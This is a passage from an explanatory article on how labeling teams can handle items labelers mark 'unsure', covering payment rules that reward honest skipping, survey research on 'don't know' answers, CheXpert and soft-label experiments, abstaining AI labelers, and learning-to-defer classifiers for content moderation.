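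Sometimes a cap reflects a real shortage of experts. Each review then takes an expert away from another post, and the price of the review doesn't account for that, so the threshold should be lower. The team would do better to work out the new threshold and put it in the guideline than to keep the old one and let labelers find out by trial and error how many escalations their manager will tolerate.

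### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou looked for a payment rule under which a labeler earns most by following the threshold. It relies on check questions, to which the team already knows the answers, mixed in at random among the others. For each check question, the rule multiplies the labeler's pay by 1/T if the answer is right, by 1 if they skipped it, and by 0 if the answer is wrong. Pay starts at the maximum times T to the power of the number of check questions, so that a perfect score earns exactly the maximum. (With T at one half, each right answer doubles the pay, hence the title of the paper.)

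If the moderation team sets T = 0.75, uses four check questions and pays at most one dollar, pay starts at 0.75⁴, or about 32 cents, and each right answer multiplies it by 4/3. The last column below shows an additive rule that Shah and Zhou give for comparison. Here it pays 25 cents for a right answer, 18.75 cents for a skip and nothing for an error.

| Right | Skipped | Wrong | Multiplied pay | Added pay |
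|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | $0.75 | $0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | $0.56 | $0.88 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | $0.32 | $0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | $0.00 | $0.75 |

This makes labelers follow the threshold, as the choice on the fourth check shows. Someone who has the first three right ends up with 75 cents if they skip it. If they answer, they get a dollar with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages p dollars, so answering is better when p is above 0.75. The same is true on earlier checks, because answering always multiplies expected pay by p/0.75 compared with skipping. Labelers can't tell which posts are checks, so they have reason to treat every post this way.

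The additive rule leads to the same choices as the multiplicative rule, but it pays more to people who do no work. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions earns 50 cents on average under the additive rule, compared with about 6 cents under the multiplicative one.

Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that rewards following the threshold and also meets a condition they call "no free lunch", which requires that a labeler who gets every attempted check question wrong receive the minimum payment. This is surprising because the condition sounds mild, yet under the rule a single error reduces the payment to the minimum, even if the labeler gets three other questions right.

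The proof shows where the harshness comes from. A labeler whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for any check question

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped,

whatever happened on the others. Take the minimum to be zero and consider a labeler with one wrong answer and three skips. By the condition, they get nothing. Now let them answer one of the skipped questions instead. The right-hand side is zero, and payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must be zero too. One wrong answer and one right answer therefore also earn nothing. Repeating the step covers the remaining questions. For a labeler with no errors, the "pay if wrong" term is zero, and the equation reduces to pay if right = pay if skipped / T, which is the multiplication rule.

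Shah and Zhou prove that a payment rule can't encourage honest skipping if it pays nothing to a labeler who skips everything. Someone less than 75% confident on every question would then have nothing to lose by guessing, which is why the rule pays 32 cents for skipping them all.

Under the rule, even a careful labeler who answers all four check questions, with a 90% chance of getting each right, has a 34% chance of losing the whole dollar. Shah and Zhou argue that people who do tens or hundreds of such tasks a day can ignore these swings in pay, and they extend the theory to people who can't. The threshold is higher for cautious people. A labeler who values money by its square root, for instance, should answer only when more than 87% sure.

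The rule also assumes that each question has one correct answer. If the team's answer to a check question is wrong, the labelers who got it right lose their pay. A moderation team would want to use check questions on which its experts firmly agree. But those tend to be the easy posts, and labelers who learn to recognize them can answer those and guess on the rest.

### What happened on Mechanical Turk

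Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They set nine tasks, from recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge in photos to transcribing speech, and assigned three groups of 35 workers to each. Workers in the first group could not skip questions and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. Those in the second could skip and were paid under the multiplicative rule. Those in the third could also state how confident they were, and were paid under an extended version of the rule. These earnings were a bonus on top of a small fixed payment.

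Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at about the same total cost or less. Anyone can lower their error rate by leaving out the hard questions, so the error rate after a majority vote is a more useful comparison. On the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers at random and took the majority answer to each question. The skip option gave a lower error rate in most cases, and in many it cut the errors by half or more.

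In the third group, workers' more confident answers were more often right. This is a reason to ask for a confidence level with each label if a team wants its training targets to reflect labelers' uncertainty.

Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. Workers saw the payment rule for only a handful of tasks and stood to gain a few dollars at most, so they were unlikely to understand it fully. Shah and Zhou also wouldn't expect moderately different amounts to change the results much. This means the experiments mostly show what happens when workers get a skip button and a warning about errors, while the claim that the exact payments matter rests on the theory. The experiments can't separate the effect of the button from the effect of the pay anyway, because the workers who got the button also got the new pay.

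In *Millionaire*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) ran their own comparison on Mechanical Turk and found that workers completed fewer answers when they could skip, a drawback that error rates don't show. With the skip option and multiplied pay, workers completed 74% of the answers on photos of bridges, 58% on dog breeds and 30% on speech clips, compared with 100%, almost 100% and 58% without the option. A moderation team with those results would have labels mostly for its easy posts, and what the model could learn would depend largely on how the team handled the rest.

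Han and colleagues promote an alternative in which an unsure worker can open a hint, such as a note that the Sydney Harbour Bridge has concrete pylons, and then answer. At their threshold of 0.75, a correct answer multiplies the pay by about 0.62 after a hint and by 1 without one, so workers who already know the answer have no reason to look. Completion was 99% or more on the two image tasks and 75% on the speech clips, and the majority votes on the images were more accurate than with either of the other methods. For moderation, a hint could be the text of the closest rule with two decided examples. This would help a labeler who has forgotten the rule, but not when no rule covers the case.

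### Does an easy way out invite low effort?

Survey researchers have long argued over whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it does harm by encouraging satisficing, which means settling for a response that is good enough to get past the question. A person who could work out an answer may tick "don't know" to avoid the effort.

In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) studied the "no opinion" option with nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to choose it. That fits the view that some respondents use it to avoid mental work, although people with less education may also have fewer settled opinions on the topics surveys cover.

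The satisficing view became the conventional wisdom, but Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, think it needs another look. They quote a respondent who answered "don't know" to a question about the federal estate tax and was then asked the same question without that option. The respondent complained that "I did not change from not knowing to knowing" in the space of a few pages. They found that leaving out the option matters mainly for people who know little about politics, and on issues that get little attention. A forced answer is most likely to be noise in those cases.

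Tests of political knowledge are a closer match for labeling than opinion questions, because their answers can be marked right or wrong. In a 2011 experiment with live interviews, Luskin and Bullock encouraged some people to guess and others to say "don't know". They found no evidence that people who said "don't know" were hiding knowledge.

Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, got the same result on two online survey platforms, but not on Mechanical Turk. According to the regressions in their *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, encouraging Mechanical Turk workers to guess reduced their "don't know" answers by 0.33 per person and raised their correct answers by 0.30, from about 2.9. Nearly all the extra answers therefore seem to have been right, far more than guessing would produce. On the other two platforms, the number of correct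 answers barely changed.

Brown and Pope attribute this to experience. Requesters on Mechanical Turk test workers' attention and check their work in other ways, so workers learn to avoid errors. The workers held back answers they knew out of caution rather than laziness. This is probably the survey result most relevant to labeling, since professional labelers face the same kind of checks. Shah and Zhou admitted only workers whose requesters had approved at least 95% of their earlier work, so their workers may have been cautious before the payment rule gave them another reason to be. The same habit could partly explain the low completion rates that Han and colleagues found, though the speech clips may simply have been hard.

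Research on image quality supports letting labelers answer "not sure." Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, let people give that answer when they couldn't tell which of two images looked more like a third, because earlier tests had found that the option reduced stress and fatigue. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, tested the option directly by asking people which of two images had more dots, with and without "not sure" as a possible answer. With the option, people reported less mental load, and the scores calculated from their answers matched the true numbers better.

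The two camps are mostly right about different tasks. Trying harder doesn't help a labeler choose between two nearly identical images, so forcing a choice only adds random answers to the data. The critics have a stronger case when effort would settle the answer. A labeler who could find the right rule in two minutes has a reason to press "unsure" after five seconds if doing so loses them nothing. Shah and Zhou's payment rule helps a little, because a labeler who looks something up and goes from 60% to 95% confidence can expect to earn 27% more by answering than by skipping, but it doesn't pay them for the two minutes.

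Even "don't know" answers that come from laziness or caution can be informative when many are counted together. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure” (2021)* compared 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who answered "don't know" explained about half the variation in how confident the others were. If a fifth of the labelers decline to judge a post, the remaining labels probably deserve less trust than usual.

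A team can find out which problem it has by borrowing the survey researchers' method. It asks labelers for their best guesses on a random sample of the posts they pass on, and has experts rule on the same posts without seeing the guesses. If labelers pass on posts when they are less than 75% confident, and their confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, about 63% of the guesses should be right. If 85% are right, labelers are passing on posts they could have decided, and the likely causes are penalties for errors or a wish to save effort. Timing may help tell these apart, since a labeler who reads a post for a minute and then escalates it is probably not trying to save effort. If only about half are right, labelers are passing on only the posts they can't judge at all, and are probably guessing on many others that should have gone to an expert.

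## What to do with the items labelers would not decide

Even when labelers leave exactly the right posts undecided, the team still has to turn those posts into training data without firm labels. The method it chooses can move the model's confidence on the same posts from 30% to 90%.

### One hundred posts, seven treatments

Suppose 100 posts that might be threats look alike to the model, and half of them break the rules. Labelers mark 30 as forbidden and 10 as allowed, and leave 60 unsure. If all 40 firm labels are correct, the unsure posts consist of 20 forbidden ones and 40 allowed ones. The model reaches its lowest loss by giving every post the same probability of being forbidden, equal to the share of "forbidden" among its training labels. The correct probability is 50%.

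| What the team does with the 60 unsure posts | "Forbidden" labels in training | Model's probability of "forbidden" | What the model does at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 30 of 40 | 75% | Forbids |
| Counts them as forbidden | 90 of 100 | 90% | Forbids |
| Counts them as allowed | 30 of 100 | 30% | Hands over |
| Keeps "unsure" as a third class | 30 of 100, plus 60 "unsure" | 30%, with 60% on "unsure" | Hands over |
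| Counts each as half forbidden | 60 of 100 | 60% | Hands over |
| Lets a first model fill them in | 75 of 100 | 75% | Forbids |
| Gets expert labels for all of them | 50 of 100 | 50% | Hands over |

Dropping the 60 posts teaches the model that they would have split three to one, as the firm labels did. At 75%, the model is just confident enough to forbid all 100 posts by itself. That confidence implies 25 errors, which would cost exactly as much as the 100 reviews they save. In fact the model makes 50 errors, which cost as much as 200 reviews. (Leaving near-tied pairs of answers out of a chat model's preference data is a form of dropping too.)

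If a team is worried about missing real threats, it is better to lower the decision threshold than to count unsure posts as forbidden, because the team can see the threshold and change it. If the team builds its caution into the labels instead, the model gives a 90% probability to a post that is about 50% likely to be forbidden, and nobody who reads that number later can tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from caution.

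Counting the unsure posts as allowed happens to lead to the right decision here, because a 30% chance of "forbidden" means 70% confidence in "allowed", which is below the threshold. If labelers had confirmed only 20 of the forbidden posts and left 70 posts unsure, the model would have 80% confidence in "allowed" and would allow every post.

Making "unsure" a third class keeps the labelers' doubt in the model's output. The model assigns 60% to "unsure", and the team can treat that as a reason to hand the post over. But the 60% is a prediction of the labelers' doubt and may have little to do with where the model itself makes mistakes. If the team gets a yes-or-no probability by ignoring "unsure" and rescaling the rest, 30% and 10% become 75% and 25%, the same as if it had dropped the unsure posts.

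Of the methods that need no expert, a soft label of one half comes closest, but one half is still a guess at the share of unsure posts that are forbidden. In the example, that share is one third (20 of 60), and soft labels of one third would give the correct 50%.

Self-training, in which a model labels the posts that labelers left undecided, adds nothing here. A first model trained on the 40 firm labels gives every unsure post a 75% chance of being forbidden, so a second model trained on those estimates also learns 75%. If the team rounds the estimates to firm labels, all 60 unsure posts become "forbidden" and the second model learns 90%. Self-training works better when the first model can tell the unsure posts apart, for instance because some resemble threats that labelers were sure about. But the first model learned only from posts that labelers could decide, and *Classification of Chest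 XRay Diseases through image processing and analysis techniques* (2026) points out that a first model's errors can carry over to the second.

Expert review costs the most but gives the right answer. The model ends up at 50% even though none of the 100 labels records any doubt, because it gets firm labels of both kinds on posts it can't tell apart. This works only because the experts judged every unsure post, not just the ones somebody chose to escalate.

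### Labels missing not at random

Dropping the unsure posts went wrong because the labelers were unsure about allowed posts more often than forbidden ones. They gave firm labels to 30 of the 50 forbidden posts but only 10 of the 50 allowed ones. This could easily happen in moderation, since a single phrase can show that a post breaks a rule, but labelers have to consider the whole post to tell that it breaks none.

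Statisticians call such labels missing not at random, meaning that a label's absence depends on what the label would have been. If the labelers had skipped posts by tossing a coin, the firm labels would have split about evenly, and the team would have lost only some data by dropping the rest. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a study of chest X-rays, also warns that leaving out uncertain labels can bias a model unless the gaps are completely random.

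The team can't tell from the firm labels how many of the unsure posts are forbidden. It would have the same 30 forbidden and 10 allowed labels if all the unsure posts were forbidden or if none were, so the true share of forbidden posts could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. To narrow that range, the team needs outside information about the unsure posts. It could have experts label a random 15 of the 60, which is a quarter of the work of a full review. If they found about 5 forbidden, the team could give the other 45 a soft label of one third. With so small a sample, the experts could easily find as few as 2 or as many as 8, which would put the model's estimate between 38% and 62%. The model would hand the posts over at any estimate in that range.

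Dropping the unsure posts can also make the model overconfident when it can tell the posts apart. Suppose posts get a score from 0 to 10 for threatening language. Labelers allow everything below 3, forbid everything above 7, and are unsure in between, where either label is about equally likely to be correct. If the team drops the middle posts, no score in the training data has both labels. Any curve that jumps from "allowed" to "forbidden" somewhere in the gap fits the data, and a steeper jump gives a lower loss. The model therefore tends to become nearly certain about almost every post in the middle, including the ones that divided the labelers. This tendency follows from how the loss works, but real training usually stops before the curve gets that steep.

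### When forced guesses do little harm

A team could avoid having undecided items by forcing labelers to guess. How much harm this does depends on whether the labelers' errors are independent or correlated.

If labelers toss a coin on the 60 posts, about 30 get each label and the model learns 60%, the same as with half-weights. If each guess has a 60% chance of being right, the model learns 58%. If nine labelers guess independently on each post and the team uses the majority label, that label is right 73% of the time and the model learns 55%. Independent errors partly cancel out, both among several votes on one post and across similar posts with one vote each. The errors that remain, if they have any effect, make the model too unsure about these posts, because random labels pull it toward an even split.

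Adding labelers doesn't help when they all share a misconception. Suppose they all mistake a line from a football chant for a threat and mark the 60 posts containing it as forbidden. The model then learns to give such posts a 90% probability of being forbidden, and collecting nine votes per post only makes the mistake look better supported.

In *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), two teams of engineers at Meta judged code changes written by an AI agent, without access to the tests that the changes had passed or failed. Of 36 changes that had failed, one team missed 33 and the other 32. The engineers could answer "undecidable", but they did so in only 36% of their ratings of failed changes and called the change correct in 54%. The two teams got mostly the same outcomes wrong, so asking a second team would have corrected little.

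### The CheXpert comparison

The classic experiment on these choices used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Each study has a label of positive, negative, uncertain or blank for each of 14 observations, such as fluid in the lungs. Uncertain labels are common. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8% of the studies are uncertain and only 6.8% are positive.

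The uncertain labels, however, came from a rule-based program that Irvin and colleagues wrote to extract labels from radiologists' reports, not from labelers choosing "unsure." The program marked a finding as uncertain if the report hedged ("may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema") or if the wording left the matter open ("heart size is stable"). A heart of stable size can be normal or enlarged, and the radiologist may have known which. On 1,000 reports that two radiologists checked, the program's score for detecting uncertainty, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.85 out of 1 overall. Among the five findings used to compare the methods, it ranged from 0.94 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) to 0.71 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

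Irvin and colleagues trained the same kind of network with five ways of handling uncertain labels. "Ignored" means they left out the uncertain label but kept the image for its other labels. In the version that treated "uncertain" as a third class, they rescaled the final probabilities over "positive" and "negative" only, so the model could not abstain.

They tested the models on 200 studies and treated the majority vote of three radiologists who had looked at the images as the correct answer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

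| Uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Counted as no | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Counted as yes | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Filled in by a first model | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Kept as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

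No method was best for every condition. Counting uncertain labels as positive was best for atelectasis, and treating them as a third class was best for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The 95% intervals are wide because there were only 200 studies. For atelectasis, the interval is 0.806 to 0.910 when uncertain labels are counted as positive and 0.759 to 0.877 when they are ignored. For cardiomegaly, it is 0.800 to 0.909 with the third class and 0.769 to 0.888 when uncertain labels are ignored.

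A difference can be real even when the intervals overlap, because every model was tested on the same images. Irvin and colleagues compared the best and worst methods for each finding with a test that accounts for this. They found a significant difference for atelectasis (yes versus no, p = 0.03) and cardiomegaly (third class versus ignoring, p < 0.01), but not for the other three findings. Picking the best and worst of five methods before testing makes a significant difference easier to find, so the result for atelectasis is not very strong.

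Irvin and colleagues' explanations are probably more useful than the ranking. They suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean it's the most likely finding, which would make "yes" a good reading. Most uncertain cases of cardiomegaly were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", so ignoring them removed the examples that the model needed to learn the difference. Reports often contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the program marked as uncertain for both. The radiologists who looked at the images often decided that these cases were atelectasis, not consolidation, so counting uncertain labels as yes was the worst choice for consolidation, at 0.899.

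The same mark therefore meant "probably yes" for one finding and "often no" for another. Its meaning probably also varies across a moderation team's rules and reason codes, so the team should estimate the share of true violations separately for each rule and reason code.

CheXpert provides little evidence about overconfidence because it compares the five methods by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A model that pushed every probability up toward 1 without changing their order would get the same AUROC. Irvin and colleagues measured calibration for their final model but did not compare the five methods on it, so the table can't show which method would make a model hand over the right cases at a 75% threshold.

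### Later tests on chest X-rays

Several later studies replaced the firm yes or no with a number in between. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) argues that counting every uncertain label the same way will produce many wrong labels. It proposes replacing each with a random number close to 1, or close to 0. *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) draws the number from a range above 0.5 to keep the model from being overconfident on uncertain cases. In the example of 100 posts, targets that average 0.7 would lower the model's output from 90% to 72%. This is an improvement, but it still assumes, without checking, that the doubtful cases lean toward "yes".

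Barbano, Tartaglione and colleagues (2021) set the uncertain labels to 0.5 in *A Two-Step Explainable Approach for COVID-19 Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. Compared with their baseline, AUROC rose for atelectasis (0.79 to 0.81), consolidation (0.90 to 0.92), edema (0.91 to 0.94) and pleural effusion (0.92 to 0.93), and fell for cardiomegaly (0.81 to 0.80). They report no confidence intervals, and most of these differences are small next to the uncertainty in the original comparison. They also rebalanced the positive and negative cases, which may explain part of the gain.

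Another option is to label uncertain items positive or negative at random. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) lists an even split between the two among the ways to handle uncertain reports. Agarwal and Sinha (2025) tried this in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* and report results equal to or slightly better than CheXpert's for some findings. This is weak evidence for random labeling, since they also changed the image size, the training time and other settings.

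All of these methods treat every uncertain label alike, although "cannot exclude" and "probably" express different degrees of doubt. *Rep-GLS* (2025) grades the wording of reports on seven levels and turns each level into a softer or firmer training target. This grading is hard to get right because, as *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes, experts disagree about what probability a hedging phrase means, and "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty. A labeling team can avoid having to interpret hedging phrases by asking labelers for a confidence level with each label.

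The rule for handling undecided items also affects the test data. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, ran their models with uncertain findings counted as positive and again with them counted as negative, in both training and testing. Their 1,349 test studies contained 45 cases of edema under the first rule and 20 under the second. Overall, models that used the reason for the X-ray beat those that used only images under both rules. But they stress that the two rules define different targets and are not two estimates of the same truth.

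Counting unsure posts as forbidden can mislead a team that wants calibrated confidence. If the moderation team does this in its test set as well, 90 of the 100 posts are labeled forbidden, and a model that outputs 90% looks perfectly calibrated. The test set needs expert answers even if the training set has none.

### Soft labels from people who said "unsure"

Pavlovic and colleagues' study of digits is closer to a real labeling project because the doubts came from the labelers themselves. The study had 480 labelers and about six labels per image.

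Collecting new labels can improve a model by correcting wrong labels and by providing soft labels. Earlier studies did not separate these effects, so Pavlovic and colleagues trained small networks on the original labels, on the majority vote of the new labels, and on soft labels made from the same new labels. The change from original to majority labels measures the effect of relabeling, and the change from majority to soft labels measures the further effect of using soft labels. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across three networks.

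| Test images | Effect of relabeling | Further effect of soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, labelers agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, labelers disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, labelers agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, labelers disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Relabeling changed only about 3% of the handwritten digits' original labels, which people had chosen, but about a third of the synthetic digits' labels, which a model had generated. On synthetic digits that everyone read the same way, most of the benefit came from correcting those labels. Comparing only the original labels with the soft ones would have made all of that benefit seem to come from softness.

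The effect on calibration was larger. Pavlovic and colleagues measured how far each network's probabilities were from the labelers' distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For their most accurate network on disputed handwritten digits, the divergence was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On disputed synthetic digits, the divergence was 1.61, 0.91 and 0.48. Where labelers agreed, majority and soft labels gave nearly the same divergence (0.18 each on handwritten digits, 0.27 and 0.26 on synthetic ones).

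The weight given to an "unsure" hardly mattered. Counting it as a full "yes" instead of half changed the divergence on disputed digits from 0.67 to 0.66 and from 0.48 to 0.47. This may not hold for yes-or-no questions. Someone unsure between a 4 and a 9 splits their vote evenly under either weighting, but in the example of 100 posts, the weight of an "unsure" directly determines the result.

The study is also relevant to letting a model supply the missing labels. Networks trained on model-generated labels had almost no tendency to be less confident on images that people were unsure about. In one network, the correlation between confidence and the share of unsure labelers was −0.10, compared with −0.72 after training on people's soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that this result applies to one method of generating labels and that other methods might do better.

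Their calibration measure compares the network with the crowd, not the truth, so if the crowd shares a misconception, a network that copies it scores well.

de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, examined how accurate soft labels have to be. In a simulation with two overlapping groups of points, they estimated the center of each group from firm labels or from exact probabilities. The probabilities gave better estimates at every sample size, and the advantage was largest with little data. One soft label of 0.75 conveys what would otherwise take three firm labels of one kind and one of the other at the same spot. Then they added random errors of about 0.1 to the probabilities while keeping the firm labels perfect. With more than about 50 points, the firm labels now gave the better estimates.

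That comparison puts soft labels at a disadvantage, since real firm labels contain errors too. When de Vries and Thierens added several kinds of noise to more realistic data, soft labels still did better in most settings. Consistent bias is more worrying than random error. Their formula for people who overestimate probabilities, at its strongest setting, turns a true probability of one third into 0.59. If the moderation team's labelers judged the 60 unsure posts that way, the model would learn 66% instead of 50%.

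### Abstentions that mark the boundary

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, use the abstention itself as data, whereas the methods described so far try to replace the missing answer. Their program chooses which items to show the labeler as it searches for the boundary between two classes. If the labeler abstains more often on items closer to the boundary, the program can locate the boundary by finding where abstentions are most frequent.

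In the simplest version, the items lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at an unknown point, say 0.3. The program asks repeatedly about items at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose labelers abstain 78%, 55% and 33% of the time at these points. They abstain significantly less at 0.75 than at 0.5, so the boundary must be closer to 0.5 than to 0.75, and the program discards everything above 0.75. It then divides the remaining range in the same way and repeats until the range is short enough. The method works even if the answers labelers do give are pure noise.

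Abstentions are useless when their rate is flat. If labelers abstain on 68% of items throughout the range from 0.2 to 0.4, their abstentions don't show where in that range the boundary lies, so the program has to rely on the firm answers. A labeler who presses "unsure" on a fixed share of posts to save effort produces this kind of flat rate.

Yan and colleagues also compare abstaining with guessing. One labeler abstains with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the item's distance from the boundary, and otherwise answers correctly. The other answers at random instead of abstaining. To locate the boundary to within ε, the program needs on the order of 1/ε questions with the labeler who abstains and 1/ε² with the one who guesses. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a precision of 0.01 takes 100 questions with the first labeler and 10,000 with the second. Yan and colleagues explain that a noisy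 label might mislead the algorithm, "but an abstention response never does".

This holds only under the theory's assumptions. One is that the abstention rate depends on distance from the boundary in the same way on both sides, and the 100 posts violate it. Labelers who find it easier to confirm that a post breaks the rules than that it follows them will abstain most on posts somewhat to the allowed side of the boundary. A program that placed the boundary where they abstain most would forbid posts it should allow. A moderation team can check for this by having experts label a sample of posts near that point.

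### AI labelers that abstain

AI models now do much of this labeling, and they can also abstain. Shahidi and colleagues' system rewrites the instructions of an AI judge instead of training a network. The judge decides whether code changes written by an AI agent are good enough to show to human reviewers. The system's labels are a by-product of everyday work. PASS means programmers adopted a change, and FAIL means they abandoned it. These labels are noisy because people also abandon good code, for instance when someone else has already fixed the problem.

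Shahidi and colleagues clean the labels with a language model they call the teacher, which reads each change together with its outcome. If the teacher can explain the outcome from what the judge will see, it keeps the label and writes down the explanation. Otherwise it abstains, and the system drops the item. The teacher almost never corrects a label.

Shahidi and colleagues tested this by flipping a quarter of the labels at random in a set of 185 changes meant to make software run faster. Among those labeled FAIL afterward, the teacher set aside 13 of the 24 good changes but only 16 of the 73 that had really been abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. Dropping equally many PASS and FAIL labels at random would have left it at 24.9%, so the abstentions carried information about which labels were wrong.

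In another setting, with 127 coding tasks whose failures showed up only in hidden tests, the share of wrong labels fell further, from 25.2% to 14.0%. But the teacher abstained on 20 of 27 true FAIL labels as well as 19 of 21 false ones. Shahidi and colleagues note that dropping every FAIL label would have done as well.

The teacher kept most of the failing changes that were labeled PASS, 19 of 22 in the first setting and 10 of 11 in the other. After the cleaning, the data from the coding tasks contained 17 failing changes, 10 of which were labeled PASS. Although the overall share of wrong labels had nearly halved, most of the failing changes left in the data now trained the judge to pass failing code. Shahidi and colleagues chose this bias deliberately, to lose as few good changes as possible, and say that a different prompt could shift it.

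These labels are also missing not at random, to an extreme degree. On a separate set of 85 coding tasks with unaltered labels, the teacher abstained on 12 of the 13 failures and none of the 72 successes. Dropping those 12 tasks would reduce the failure rate in the data from 15% to about 1%.

A judge tuned on the cleaned labels agreed more often with what programmers later decided. On 17 new changes, it approved all 8 that programmers adopted and rejected 5 of the 9 they abandoned, while the old judge approved 6 and rejected 4. Shahidi and colleagues do not report a run on the same data without the abstentions, so the improvement may come from the new instructions alone.

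The abstentions may be more useful for showing where information is missing than for filtering the data. The teacher abstained on 60% of the changes that programmers abandoned after review, but on only 5.5% of those they adopted. Among the abandoned changes for which reviewers gave a reason, the reason concerned a problem visible in the code in 13 of the 19 cases the teacher kept and 14 of the 38 it abstained on. Many abstentions therefore marked cases in which the judge lacked the information to predict the outcome, and better labels or instructions would not supply it.

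## Training a classifier to hand over decisions

Once the moderation team has turned its undecided posts into training data, it can train a classifier to label new posts. The team needs a separate target to teach the classifier which posts to pass to an expert. It could use the posts that labelers escalated, the posts on which the classifier has low confidence, or the posts on which an expert would do better than the classifier. These groups overlap, but the choice between them can change whether a given post goes to an expert.

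### Three targets and their decision rules

In imitation, the team uses the log of escalations to train a model to predict, from the post alone, whether a labeler would have escalated it. The team then hands over posts with a predicted chance above 50%. This requires no expert answers or correct labels, but it copies the labelers' limits, which may differ from the model's.

Selective prediction uses the classifier's confidence instead of the labelers' choices. With the team's costs, the classifier decides when its top label has a probability of at least 75% and hands the post over otherwise, which is Chow's reject rule again. Alternatively, the team fixes the share of posts it can review, say a tenth, and hands over the tenth with the lowest confidence. Both versions need correct labels but no information about the experts, so they don't distinguish posts that experts find easy from posts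 that baffle them.

Learning to defer compares the classifier with the person who would take over. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.25, handing over is cheaper when

P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > 0.25.

If experts were always right, this would mean handing over the decision whenever the model is less than 75% likely to be right, as in selective prediction. The two methods differ where experts make mistakes.

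Learning to defer also needs the most data, because each training post must have a correct label and, separately, an expert's answer. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Who Should Predict?* that the two are different even when both come from people. For a chest X-ray, the label could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert's answer could come from one other radiologist who had no part in that consensus. If the moderation team uses one expert's ruling as both, the expert always matches the label and looks infallible, even on images too blurred for anyone to read.

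### Four kinds of post

The table applies the three rules to four kinds of post, using made-up figures. It assumes for now that the model's confidence equals its accuracy. The arithmetic posts are loan offers, which the content rules forbid above a certain yearly interest rate. Labelers would have to work out the rate from a weekly fee, and many escalate instead.

| Kind of post | Model right | Labelers escalate | Expert right | Imitation | Confidence rule (75%) | Learning to defer |
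|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 55% | 80% | 55% | Hands over | Hands over | Decides |
| Specialist term | 60% | 70% | 95% | Hands over | Hands over | Hands over |
| Slang that labelers misread with confidence | 60% | 5% | 95% | Decides | Hands over | Hands over |
| Arithmetic | 97% | 60% | 95% | Hands over | Decides | Decides |

Imitation sends the experts blurred images, which they can't read either, and loan offers, on which the model is slightly better than they are. It doesn't send them the slang posts, where an expert would help a lot, because labelers didn't know they were misreading those posts. The confidence rule handles the slang and the arithmetic correctly but still sends the experts blurred images, while learning to defer makes the right choice in all four cases.

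With 100 posts of each kind, and each error counted as four reviews, learning to defer has a total loss equivalent to 432 reviews. The confidence rule's loss is 532, slightly worse than the 512 for a model that never hands anything over. Imitation's loss is 680, worse than the 640 for a model that hands over every post. Without the blurred images, the confidence rule would do exactly as well as learning to defer.

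(Deciding a blurred image at 55% accuracy is hardly a good outcome. The team might do better to ask the user to upload the picture again, but a paid review won't help.)

The confidence rule handles slang correctly only if the model's confidence reflects its low accuracy there. If labelers all misread a phrase in the same way, a model trained on their answers can become 95% confident while being right 60% of the time. The rule then keeps the slang posts too, and its cost rises from 532 to 572. Soft labels preserve disagreement among labelers, so they don't help when the labelers all agree.

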